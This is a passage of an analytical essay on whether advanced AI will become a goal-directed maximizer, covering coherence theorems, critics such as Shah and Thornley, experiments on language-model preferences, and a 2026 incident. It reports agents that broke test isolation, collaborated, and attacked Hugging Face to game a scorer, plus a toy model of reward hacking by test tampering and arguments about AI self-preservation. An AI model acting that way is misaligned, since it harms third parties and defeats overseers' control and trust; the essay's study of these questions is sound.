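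The drive to self-improvement can also conflict with the drive to preserve goals. According to AI Frontiers, the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in 2024 that a rational AI may not want to create a more powerful version of itself, because it can't be sure that the new version would share its goals. Omohundro had expected systems to modify themselves only after careful study, but Salib argued that study might not be enough. The drive to self-improvement therefore depends on the AI having solved the problem of aligning the new version with its own goals.

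### The axioms and the money pump

The mathematics behind the description claim comes from von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved their theorem in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
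- **Transitivity:** if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- **Continuity:** if it ranks M between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a 50% chance of L to a 50% chance of M when the other half of the gamble is the same. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is the same probability-weighted sum as for an action: EU(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ).

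The numbers in a utility function come from the agent's choices. Suppose it prefers a holiday to a book and a book to nothing. We can set U(nothing) = 0 and U(holiday) = 1. If it is indifferent between the book and a 30% chance of the holiday, then U(book) = 0.3. If we doubled every number or added five to each, they would still describe the same choices, so the scale is arbitrary.

The theorem assumes the axioms, so obeying them needs a separate justification. For transitivity, the usual one is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It has A again but is $3 poorer. The agent preferred each item to the one it gave up, but if it also prefers more money to less, it is worse off by its own standards. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy,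 because refusing every swap would certainly have done better.

To illustrate independence, he adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If U($0) = 0 and U($1 million) = 1, the first preference requires U($5 million) to be below 1.11 and the second requires it to be above 1.11, so no utility function fits both.

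Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play, and a switch sets the prize to either a certain million (position A) or a 90% chance of five million (position B). Before the toss, A gives the agent a 50% chance of one million and B gives it a 45% chance of five million. The agent prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the toss lets it play, it now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. If not, it has still lost the first penny.

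Both pumps work only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that foresaw the second payment could refuse the first, leaving it with a gamble it liked less but no certain loss. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that his examples were intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He named Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility, though he did not know how to demonstrate it simply.

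In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Bales examines an argument inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky. The argument is roughly that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and that only agents that act like expected utility maximizers can avoid it, so advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximizer. Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands. Some critics attack its premises, while others accept its conclusion but deny that it is worrying.

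### Shah: any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that a system can maximize some utility function without pursuing a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* states his case in two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed.

To prove the first premise, let h be everything that has happened up to some moment and a the action that follows. Define U(h, a) as 1 if a is what the system would in fact do after h, and 0 if it isn't. The system then scores 1, the highest possible score, at every moment. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. Over ten moments it scores 10 on this function, whereas a robot that stopped twitching for one moment to seize a power station would score at most 9. The twitching robot is a perfect maximizer, but it has no use for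 resources and will not stop anyone from unplugging it.

The same freedom applies to the money pump. If preferences can cover whole histories and not just final positions, an agent that pays $3 to go from A through C and B back to A may have wanted the trip. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace imagines an airline that boasts of having pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home, when the customer simply wanted to visit Paris.

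Shah argues that an agent isn't necessarily dangerous just because it can be described as maximizing a utility function. The money pump argument works only if we assume that the agent cares about which state it ends up in, and the axioms don't include that assumption.

Grace replies that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent with conflicting preferences about ordinary outcomes does badly by its own standards, so it has a reason to resolve the conflicts, which should make its behaviour serve some set of outcomes more consistently. Other defenders argue that training would probably remove a tendency to make circular trades, because developers grade results and a system that goes in circles finishes fewer tasks.

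This is a good reply, but it defends the pressure claim by appealing to how people train AI. Shah accepts arguments of that kind and thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he denies that mathematics alone shows they must.

Requiring the utility function to be short also gives the description claim some content. If a robot either twitches or stays still at each of 1,000 moments, a utility function built by Shah's method needs an entry for each moment, so it is no shorter than a record of what the robot did. The goal "win at chess" takes a few words and helps predict thousands of moves. Saying that a system maximizes a short utility function is therefore a prediction, but someone has to check it for each system.

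Critics may also have attacked a stronger claim than Yudkowsky meant to make. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of his forecasting record, includes a part about coherence arguments. Its author later said that this part needed more caveats or could be left out, after Shah and another reader pointed to a more favourable interpretation. The most defensible reading is probably that if a system pursues goals well, expected utility is a good way to model it. On that reading, the theorem can't be used to show that the system pursues goals in the first place.

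### Thornley: preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against the premise that only expected utility maximizers avoid exploitation. His essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) quotes several versions of it, including the claim that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who obey their axioms have a utility function, but not that agents who break them must pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no other theorem proves this either.

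His counterexample drops completeness. Let A be a week by the sea, A+ the same week plus $10, and B a week in the mountains. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It isn't indifferent between A and B, because then it would prefer A+ to B. An extra $10 often wouldn't settle a person's choice between two very different holidays either.

Without a further rule, this agent could be exploited. Starting with A+, it could accept a swap for B, since it has no preference between them, and then swap B for A for the same reason. It would then be certainly worse off, with A instead of A+. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent can still swap A+ for B, but having turned down A+, it refuses A and keeps B, which it doesn't consider worse than A+. The rule prevents the sure loss without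 filling the gap in the agent's preferences.

The agent's refusal of A depends on its history. If the same agent had started with B and never been offered A+, it could have accepted A. A defender of the coherence argument might object that the refusal reveals a preference for B, which would fill the gap in practice, but no fixed ranking of A and B explains both choices.

A more serious objection is that gaps in an agent's preferences leave it worse off on average even when they never cause a certain loss. Suppose an agent values comfort and scenery, has no exchange rate between them, and changes its plans only if neither gets worse. A fair coin decides which of two offers it will receive. One adds 10 points of comfort and removes 1 point of scenery, and the other adds 10 points of scenery and removes 1 point of comfort. The agent refuses each offer when it considers them one at a time. If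 it decided in advance to accept whichever offer came, it could expect to gain 4.5 points of both comfort and scenery. An agent that can choose its policies in advance therefore has some reason to fix an exchange rate, which is most of what a utility function provides.

Thornley therefore shows that an agent can avoid sure loss without complete preferences, but agents that can plan ahead and revise themselves still face some pressure to complete them. The strength of that pressure depends on how often the offers that create it arise. His result may also be useful to designers, because an agent with no preference between being switched off soon and later might not give up anything to influence the timing. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have gaps of this kind in their preferences.

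### Drexler: services in place of an agent

The objections so far accept that there will be a single agent whose preferences we can ask about. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned this in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and another test the designs. People could automate AI research this way, with some services proposing new methods and others evaluating them. The collection as a whole could be superintelligent without having a goal of its own. AI Impacts cites a passage in the report as related to Shah's argument.

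Drexler's proposal removes the premise that great capability requires one system with one lasting goal, but there would still be demand for such systems. A company that buys separate services for research, design, purchasing and sales still needs somebody to coordinate them, and it would save money by having a machine do it. A service's task can also be less bounded than it looks. "Increase our profits this year" has a deadline, but it may still require plans that involve everything the company does.

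Language models fit Drexler's picture only partly. Developers sell them as a service, and a request usually ends when the work is done. But one general network translates, designs and tests, and ordinary software can keep it running as an agent for long periods. He seems to have been right that useful AI doesn't need a permanent goal, but less right about specialization.

### Gallow: from random goals to dangerous means

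The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants nearly all the assumptions of the critics' opponents. He assumes a rational agent with randomly drawn desires and asks whether it will tend to choose the means on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition.

A simple model shows why one might expect an agent to prefer staying on. Suppose the agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If we assign all ten outcomes random values independently, each is equally likely to be the best. The best outcome is among the nine in 90% of cases, so the agent usually prefers to stay on.

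Having more possible outcomes helps the agent only if it can choose among them. If chance picks one of the nine outcomes instead, staying on is worth their average. When the random values are distributed symmetrically around the middle, that average beats the single outcome only half the time.

Gallow similarly found in 2024 that rational agents tend to favor choices that keep more options open, leave less to chance and preserve their present desires. He did not find that they generally favor the other means on Bostrom's list. According to AI Frontiers, he concluded that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but comes nowhere near showing that catastrophe is the default outcome.

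This means we can't infer that a rational agent with unknown goals is probably dangerous, but that matters less if we know something about its goals. Developers train systems to achieve things in the world rather than drawing their goals at random, and money, computing power and time are useful for most of those things. An agent will use a resource if doing so raises its score and destroys nothing it cares about. The second condition is substantial, because an agent trained on human examples might care about many things that a randomly drawn goal would leave out.

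### What long tasks require

Defenders of the early view have a reply that doesn't depend on axioms or random goals. Some tasks take weeks or months, and nobody can foresee every obstacle. A system that completes them reliably must notice when its plan is failing and find another way to the result. Soares made this kind of argument in 2023. He called this pattern of behaviour "wanting" and left open what produces it.

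Suppose each step of a task goes wrong 1% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. A system that never checks its work finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the failure rate per step falls to 0.1%, and it finishes the longer task 61% of the time. Training that rewards finished tasks will therefore strongly favour a system that keeps correcting its course towards the result, whether it does so with an explicit utility function, learned habits or written reasoning.

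The reply is a version of the pressure claim, and it holds up against the objections better than the coherence argument does. Shah's twitching robot would fail every long task. Thornley's agent could succeed, but it would have to pursue the task firmly even if its other preferences had gaps. Some of Drexler's services would need the same persistence if they took on projects lasting months. Gallow's random desires no longer matter, because the task supplies the goal.

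It also supports a narrower conclusion than the early writers drew. A system that works hard to finish a project has a reason to keep its access to files and money, and perhaps to avoid being switched off, until the project is done. That doesn't mean it wants anything afterwards, or that it would sacrifice everything else to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. People can be very persistent at work and still stop at the end of the day. A developer can also train a system to treat a request to stop as part of the task, although this works against training it to get around obstacles.

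Defenders of the older conclusion need to show that training on long tasks gives a system goals that carry over from one task to the next and that it pursues without limit. Decision theory can't settle that, but experiments that measure whether a model's preferences remain stable across requests can provide some evidence.

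## What language models show when tested for stable goals

A system with stable goals should rank outcomes similarly each time someone asks, and work harder for those it ranks higher. Researchers have tested language models for both. The results are easier to interpret alongside a rival account, which explains the models' behavior through imitation rather than goals.

### One network, many characters

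Pretraining text comes from a vast number of writers with different goals, and a network has to imitate all of them to predict the text well. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described such a network as a simulator, which can produce a chess player who wants to win or a salesman who wants his commission without having those goals itself. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) also cites 2023 work by Shanahan and colleagues, which describes a model as a superposition of many possible characters with no single stable identity.

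The simplest version of the idea is a weighted average. If c stands for a character, then

P(next words | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next words | text, c), summed over all characters.

Suppose the text so far could equally well come from a patient teacher or a sarcastic commenter, and that the teacher's next sentence is an insult 2% of the time and the commenter's 40% of the time. Once an insult appears, the probability that the commenter is speaking rises from 50% to 95%, and more insults will probably follow. (These figures are invented.)

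A mixture like this can have incoherent preferences even if every character in it is coherent. For example, three equally likely characters might rank three outcomes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the mixture's majority preferences form a cycle. If one character has more than half the weight, there is no cycle, because the majority preference always matches that character's.

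Later persona accounts add that post-training selects one character, usually a helpful assistant, and makes it dominant. Ajayi and colleagues report that experiments have linked personas to stable patterns inside networks, so the character seems to be more than superficial. Research on emergent misalignment also suggests this, because narrow training on bad conduct brought out a generally bad character.

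These accounts make predictions that the maximizer picture does not. A model with only pretraining should lack a settled ranking of its own, and post-training should make its choices more coherent whatever its size. Giving it a new role or setting should change its answers, because the role or setting is evidence about who is speaking. Its values should resemble those of some recognisable kind of person, including that person's inconsistencies. A maximizer, by contrast, should keep the same ranking under any wording and become more consistent as it becomes more capable, because inconsistent choices achieve less of its goal.

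### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The main evidence for coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

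They then gave every outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for answers that change from one attempt to the next. The predicted probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer finds the values that best fit the observed choices. For example, suppose that every variance is 0.5 and that a model picks A over B and B over C 84% of the time. The fitted means are then one point apart, and the formula predicts that the model will pick A over C 98% of the time. If the model's actual choices between A and C were close to even, no set of means would fit well. The test is therefore whether the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting.

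The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce them 25% of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

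Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. This resembles Omohundro's drive to preserve goals, but Mazeika and colleagues noted that it does not show that models resist changes to their values.

Other results in the same paper fit the persona account at least as well. The fitted utilities of different companies' models became more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping pretraining data. Larger models also discounted future money hyperbolically, as people do. An agent that discounts this way might divide the value of a sum due in n months by (1 + 0.2n). It prefers $100 now to $110 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $92 to it. But it prefers $110 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, and after twelve months it will prefer the $100. People reverse their preferences in this predictable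 way, and Omohundro expected capable systems to remove that weakness from themselves.

### Asking the same thing in another way

In the most widely discussed finding of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on its choices about different numbers of people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result came partly from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and found that it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle option, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

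The neutral answers may hide a real preference, because developers train models to avoid saying that some lives matter more than others. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates. Nor did they test whether GPT-4o picks the larger number of lives whenever the numbers differ, as it should if it values all lives equally. Still, the experiment exposes a limit of the forced-choice method. An agent like Thornley's, which has no preference between some options, can't show this if the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". The format imposes completeness, one of the axioms that a coherence test should be testing.

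Khan and colleagues found similar instability in other tests of five leading models. Reversing the order of the answers on an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of a phrase, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models rated job application letters written to express different cultural values. Telling a model to act as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings of the same letters on three of the six cultural dimensions. The persona account predicts this kind of sensitivity to role.

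Ajayi and colleagues looked for incoherence without changing the format. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse variations of each, making a ladder of seven steps. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. They compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death, and asked about every pair 20 times. A coherent model should pick the ladder option at least as often with each step up. If it prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, but saving the alligator to great happiness, its preferences are circular, because it also prefers great happiness to mild happiness.

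When models compared the steps of a ladder with each other, they ordered them correctly 97.3% of the time. When they compared the steps with a fixed alternative, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went down.

| Model | Intact sequences, reasoning off | Intact sequences, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
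| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering improved coherence in five of the six models. Size did not improve it consistently, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than both the smaller and the larger model in its family. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. However, developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so size is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

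The 59.5% figure understates how consistently the sequences rise, because one small dip in any of the six moves between seven steps disqualifies the whole sequence. If each move were independent, a model that got 92% of the moves right would produce about 60% of its sequences without a dip. The sequences do mostly rise, and a smooth rising curve fits them closely. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. A rough ranking is enough to avoid circular preferences among three outcomes picked at random from 500, because they will usually be far apart in value. The seven-step sequences compare outcomes that are close in value, which requires a more precise ranking.

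*Incoherent Values?*, in its online summary, finds strong support for the persona account in a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained. That version kept 10.1% of its sequences intact, against 79.5% for the post-trained version with reasoning off. The account predicts the direction of this difference, but its size is doubtful. The researchers scored the pretrained version from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, which are fine-grained enough to register tiny dips. They scored the other models by counting answers at a setting that removes most randomness, so a model that rejects the ladder option every time scores zero at all seven steps and passes. Opus 4.6 had the best score in the study, and its average curve was notably flat.

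Two more papers find partial consistency in models' choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models sets of moral dilemmas and checked whether a single ranking of moral principles could explain each set of choices. It could in 36 of 60 sets, but in only 8 did the model apply the ranking decisively, with probabilities of at least nine in ten. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, fitting one ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews tests of whether models obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The tests found widespread violations, though fewer in later models and in models that reason for longer. Researchers have also built working money pumps against language models, so the sure losses that Omohundro and Yudkowsky warned of do happen to today's systems, though the systems are still useful.

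### Whether models work for what they prefer

A ranking of outcomes is a goal only if it affects what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models for such an effect. They first fitted utilities by Mazeika's method, which predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then gave the models four writing tasks, framed as competitions in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. They paired each entry written for an outcome the model ranked high with one written for an outcome it ranked low, and a panel of other language models judged the pairs without seeing the outcomes.

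The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have written better entries, since those written after a plea about the importance of the competition won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time.

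This is a more serious problem for the maximizer picture than the dips on the ladders. The effect of the plea shows that the models had not been doing their best for either mildly good or very good outcomes, so a defender cannot argue that a maximizer loses nothing by effort and would do its best for both. A better defence is that a model has little reason to believe in an imaginary sponsor. That may be right, but when the same sponsor's money would go to a plainly harmful cause, the models wrote worse entries, which won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose. The models therefore responded to consequences where training had taught them to, but their own fitted rankings made no difference.

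*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in strategic games. When researchers asked models directly about their preferences, the answers suggested more concern for other players and the environment than the models showed in play, where they favoured their own payoff. Part of the gap could come from poor play, since according to the paper, its method can't fully separate preferences from mistakes. The gap shows that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to a system's goals, but it doesn't show that the system has none, because people also describe themselves as more generous than they are.

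### Random and systematic failures

If models lack stable goals, their failures should be scattered instead of pushing towards some particular wrong result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how scattered they are. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 10, a model that answers 14 every time has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the total variance divided by the total error. This ratio is 0 for the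 first model and 1 for the second.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questionnaires. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question also had more scattered errors than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate on average.

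Model size had mixed effects. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less scattered than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, which is compatible with the ladder results. Extra reasoning seems to help, but an unusually long attempt at a question may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

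Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the paper and its publicity shift between the technical measure and the everyday meaning. The two can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical small model with a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4 has an error-incoherence of 20%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 scores 67%, even though its variance is half as large and its total error is 3 rather than 20. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would explain the results equally well. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures that need different remedies.

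A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed to tests of how long a task models can complete, run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It would be odd for models to become less coherent while they finish ever longer tasks. But models can finish longer tasks while their errors become less coherent, because error-incoherence describes only the failures that remain.

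The measure also provides little evidence about goals. A chess player's errors can vary widely from game to game even though she always wants to win. To find out whether models consistently pursue a wrong goal, researchers need tasks on which training might have taught them one. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training target was not meaningfully wrong for the tasks they used. They say that where the target is wrong, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models follow their training target more closely. *The Hot Mess of AI* is therefore good evidence that current models often fail because they are unreliable, but it doesn't show much about what a reliable model would aim for.

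### From imitation to optimization

Most of these tests concern habits that models first learned by imitation. A May 2025 AI Frontiers essay co-written by Peter Salib argues that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could weaken those habits. This training, like AlphaZero's, rewards correct results regardless of the method used, so models' goals may drift from human ones as developers rely on it more.

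The difference between the two kinds of training is easy to see in an example. Suppose that people who face a stubborn bug try to fix it 60% of the time, admit defeat 39% of the time and tamper with the test 1% of the time. A perfect imitator does the same. Now suppose that an attempted fix passes the test half the time, an admission of defeat never does and tampering always does. If each round of training multiplies the share of each method by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%, they change like this:

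| Rounds of training | Try to fix it | Admit defeat | Tamper with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| 5 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| 10 | 6% | 0% | 94% |

Real training is gentler than this example, and developers can prevent the outcome by catching the tampering and scoring it as a failure. But the example shows how optimization can turn behaviour that is rare in people into a habit. Admitting defeat, which is common in people and useful for safety, disappears in the first round. If a fix is impossible, tampering takes over immediately because nothing else earns a reward.

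The essay is right about what this training rewards, but AlphaZero is a poor example of a drift in goals. Its moves look strange, but it has the same aim as any human player. Pursuing an ordinary goal by strange methods can cause harm, but it is different from having a strange goal. The essay is also inconsistent about where reasoning ability came from. It first attributes gains in reasoning mostly to imitating people, and uses this against the old arguments, but then describes how reasoning models depend on optimization.

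Hägele and colleagues give a reason to think the drift towards optimization will be slow. A language model isn't an optimizer before reinforcement learning, and they argue that turning it into one takes considerable effort, because systems that optimize a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. This argument has the same weakness as the one that treats an AI's goals as a random draw, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Developers are also making that effort, since customers pay for agents that finish their tasks.

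AI Frontiers adds that even human-like goals would not make AI safe. People compete for scarce resources, sometimes violently, and human-like AIs might compete with people in the same way. The essay proposes giving sufficiently capable AIs some basic legal rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they gain more from cooperation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed case of language models persistently pursuing a goal outside an experiment on goals comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent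 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Perhaps 30 to 40% of the test's targets could not be solved within the rules, and the agents given those targets looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The effort lasted days, and some agents assigned work to others.

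The argument from long tasks predicts this behaviour. The test gave the agents their goal, and they treated access to another company's computers as a means to achieving it. They didn't stop when they met an obstacle or a rule, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions. Instrumental convergence is therefore no longer just theoretical, at least for seeking information and access.

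Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks in order to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit the picture of separate maximizers each pursuing its own score. Many of them gave up less than it appears, because other agents recruited those that had little working time left or had probably spoiled their own chances already. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing from helping. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers", along with a belief that the group's research would be widely useful. One researcher pointed out that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings. Loyalty to a team that has decided to cheat is also a familiar human trait, so the persona account explains the agents' motive rather well. It doesn't explain their persistence as well, because imitation alone would probably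 not have produced it.

The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, which is the most important question for this debate. It also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and OpenAI withheld some details of its training. The investigators also relied on another OpenAI model to read most of the material, and warned that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular runs of reinforcement learning reinforced such behaviour. If they did, the incident would be direct evidence that optimization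 is changing what models pursue.

### The three claims about maximization

The design claim, that an advanced system contains a utility function and searches for the action that scores highest on it, has failed for language models. Mazeika and colleagues could read a model's ranking of outcomes from its activations, but a network that predicts what people will say needs to represent their preferences anyway. Nobody has shown a model using such a ranking to choose its actions, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest the models they tested did not. Omohundro's version of the claim, which concerns systems that have rewritten themselves many times, is untested.

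The description claim, that a system chooses as if it were maximizing some utility function, does better. One function predicts a model's answers to a fixed set of forced choices very well. It predicts much less when the format changes, or when the model has to write an essay or play a game. A separate function for each situation would fit, but Shah showed that any behaviour fits some function, so such a fit would not support the claim. The claim has failed as a description of present models across situations. Yudkowsky made it about a superintelligence, for which it remains untested. Later models and models that reason are more consistent, which gives his view some support.

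Omohundro expected systems to become maximizers by finding and repairing their own weaknesses, so that nobody could exploit them. Present models remain exploitable, and the pressure on them comes instead from developers who reward finished tasks. The evidence so far partly supports this revised account, because post-training and reasoning seem to make choices more coherent and the agents in July were extremely persistent. It is harder to tell whether training also produces goals that outlast a task. An experiment could give a model a series of unrelated tasks, with no memory of earlier ones, and in each task offer it the chance to sacrifice some of its success for the same outcome outside the task. A model with a lasting goal would keep taking that chance, even as the tasks and the wording changed.

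## Why capability was expected to arrive suddenly from a small core

How much a system's goals matter depends on how powerful it becomes and how much warning people get first. Yudkowsky expected little warning. He thought a modest program might become more powerful than the rest of the world within days or a couple of years. That expectation combines four claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

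| Claim | How it could fail on its own |
|---|---|
| **Compact core:** general intelligence rests on a few deep ideas that a small program can contain | Intelligence is a mass of separate skills and facts |
| **Threshold:** a system's abilities jump once it has the whole core | The core is simple, but abilities grow gradually as developers enlarge the system |
| **Acceleration:** the system then improves itself faster and faster | Each improvement is harder to find than the last |
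| **Decisive lead:** the first project to get there outgrows everybody else | Ideas leak, and many projects speed up together |

### The brain as evidence for a compact core

Yudkowsky's evidence for a compact core came mainly from the human brain. In a live 2011 rematch of his debate with Hanson, he pointed out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he took to be junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the design of the whole body, including the brain, so the design can't be very complicated, however hard it is to understand. From his reading in cognitive science, he guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a mind, and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this number was based more on intuition than on measurement.

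He then compared people with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA and have almost exactly the same brain areas, and their ancestors separated only about five million years ago. Natural selection can't quickly add a complex new mechanism. If a mechanism needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only about one individual in a thousand has all ten, so the parts have to spread one at a time. Yudkowsky concluded that humans differ from chimpanzees by a thin layer of changes on top of a shared design, even though only humans build spacecraft and take part in the economy.

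Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its content. He compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because millions of people there do specific things well. A better-planned city in an empty desert would attract few of them. He also suggested that chimpanzees mostly lack the social skills to work under instruction, and doubted that their thinking ability was what limited them. Humans probably had language a million years ago, he said, but gained most of their power later, as they accumulated culture. He thought the rest of us would still outcompete a group of people with better brains if they were isolated in a forest.

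The size of the genome limits how much design the genes can carry, but not how much a brain can learn. A short learning procedure can fill a very large memory, so Yudkowsky could be right about the procedure and Hanson about the content. For a compact core to produce a sudden rise in capability, the machine must also acquire its content quickly. Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that a well-designed mind would do so because it would need much less data and computation than a person. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and it could then learn the rest from a large store of electronic data. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't support this claim, since every human child still takes many years to learn what adults know.

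### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that people tend to picture intelligence as a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two men would be almost side by side, because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement. An AI might therefore take decades to reach the level of the village idiot and then pass Einstein soon afterwards. Observers would see a sudden leap, even though the AI had been improving at a constant rate.

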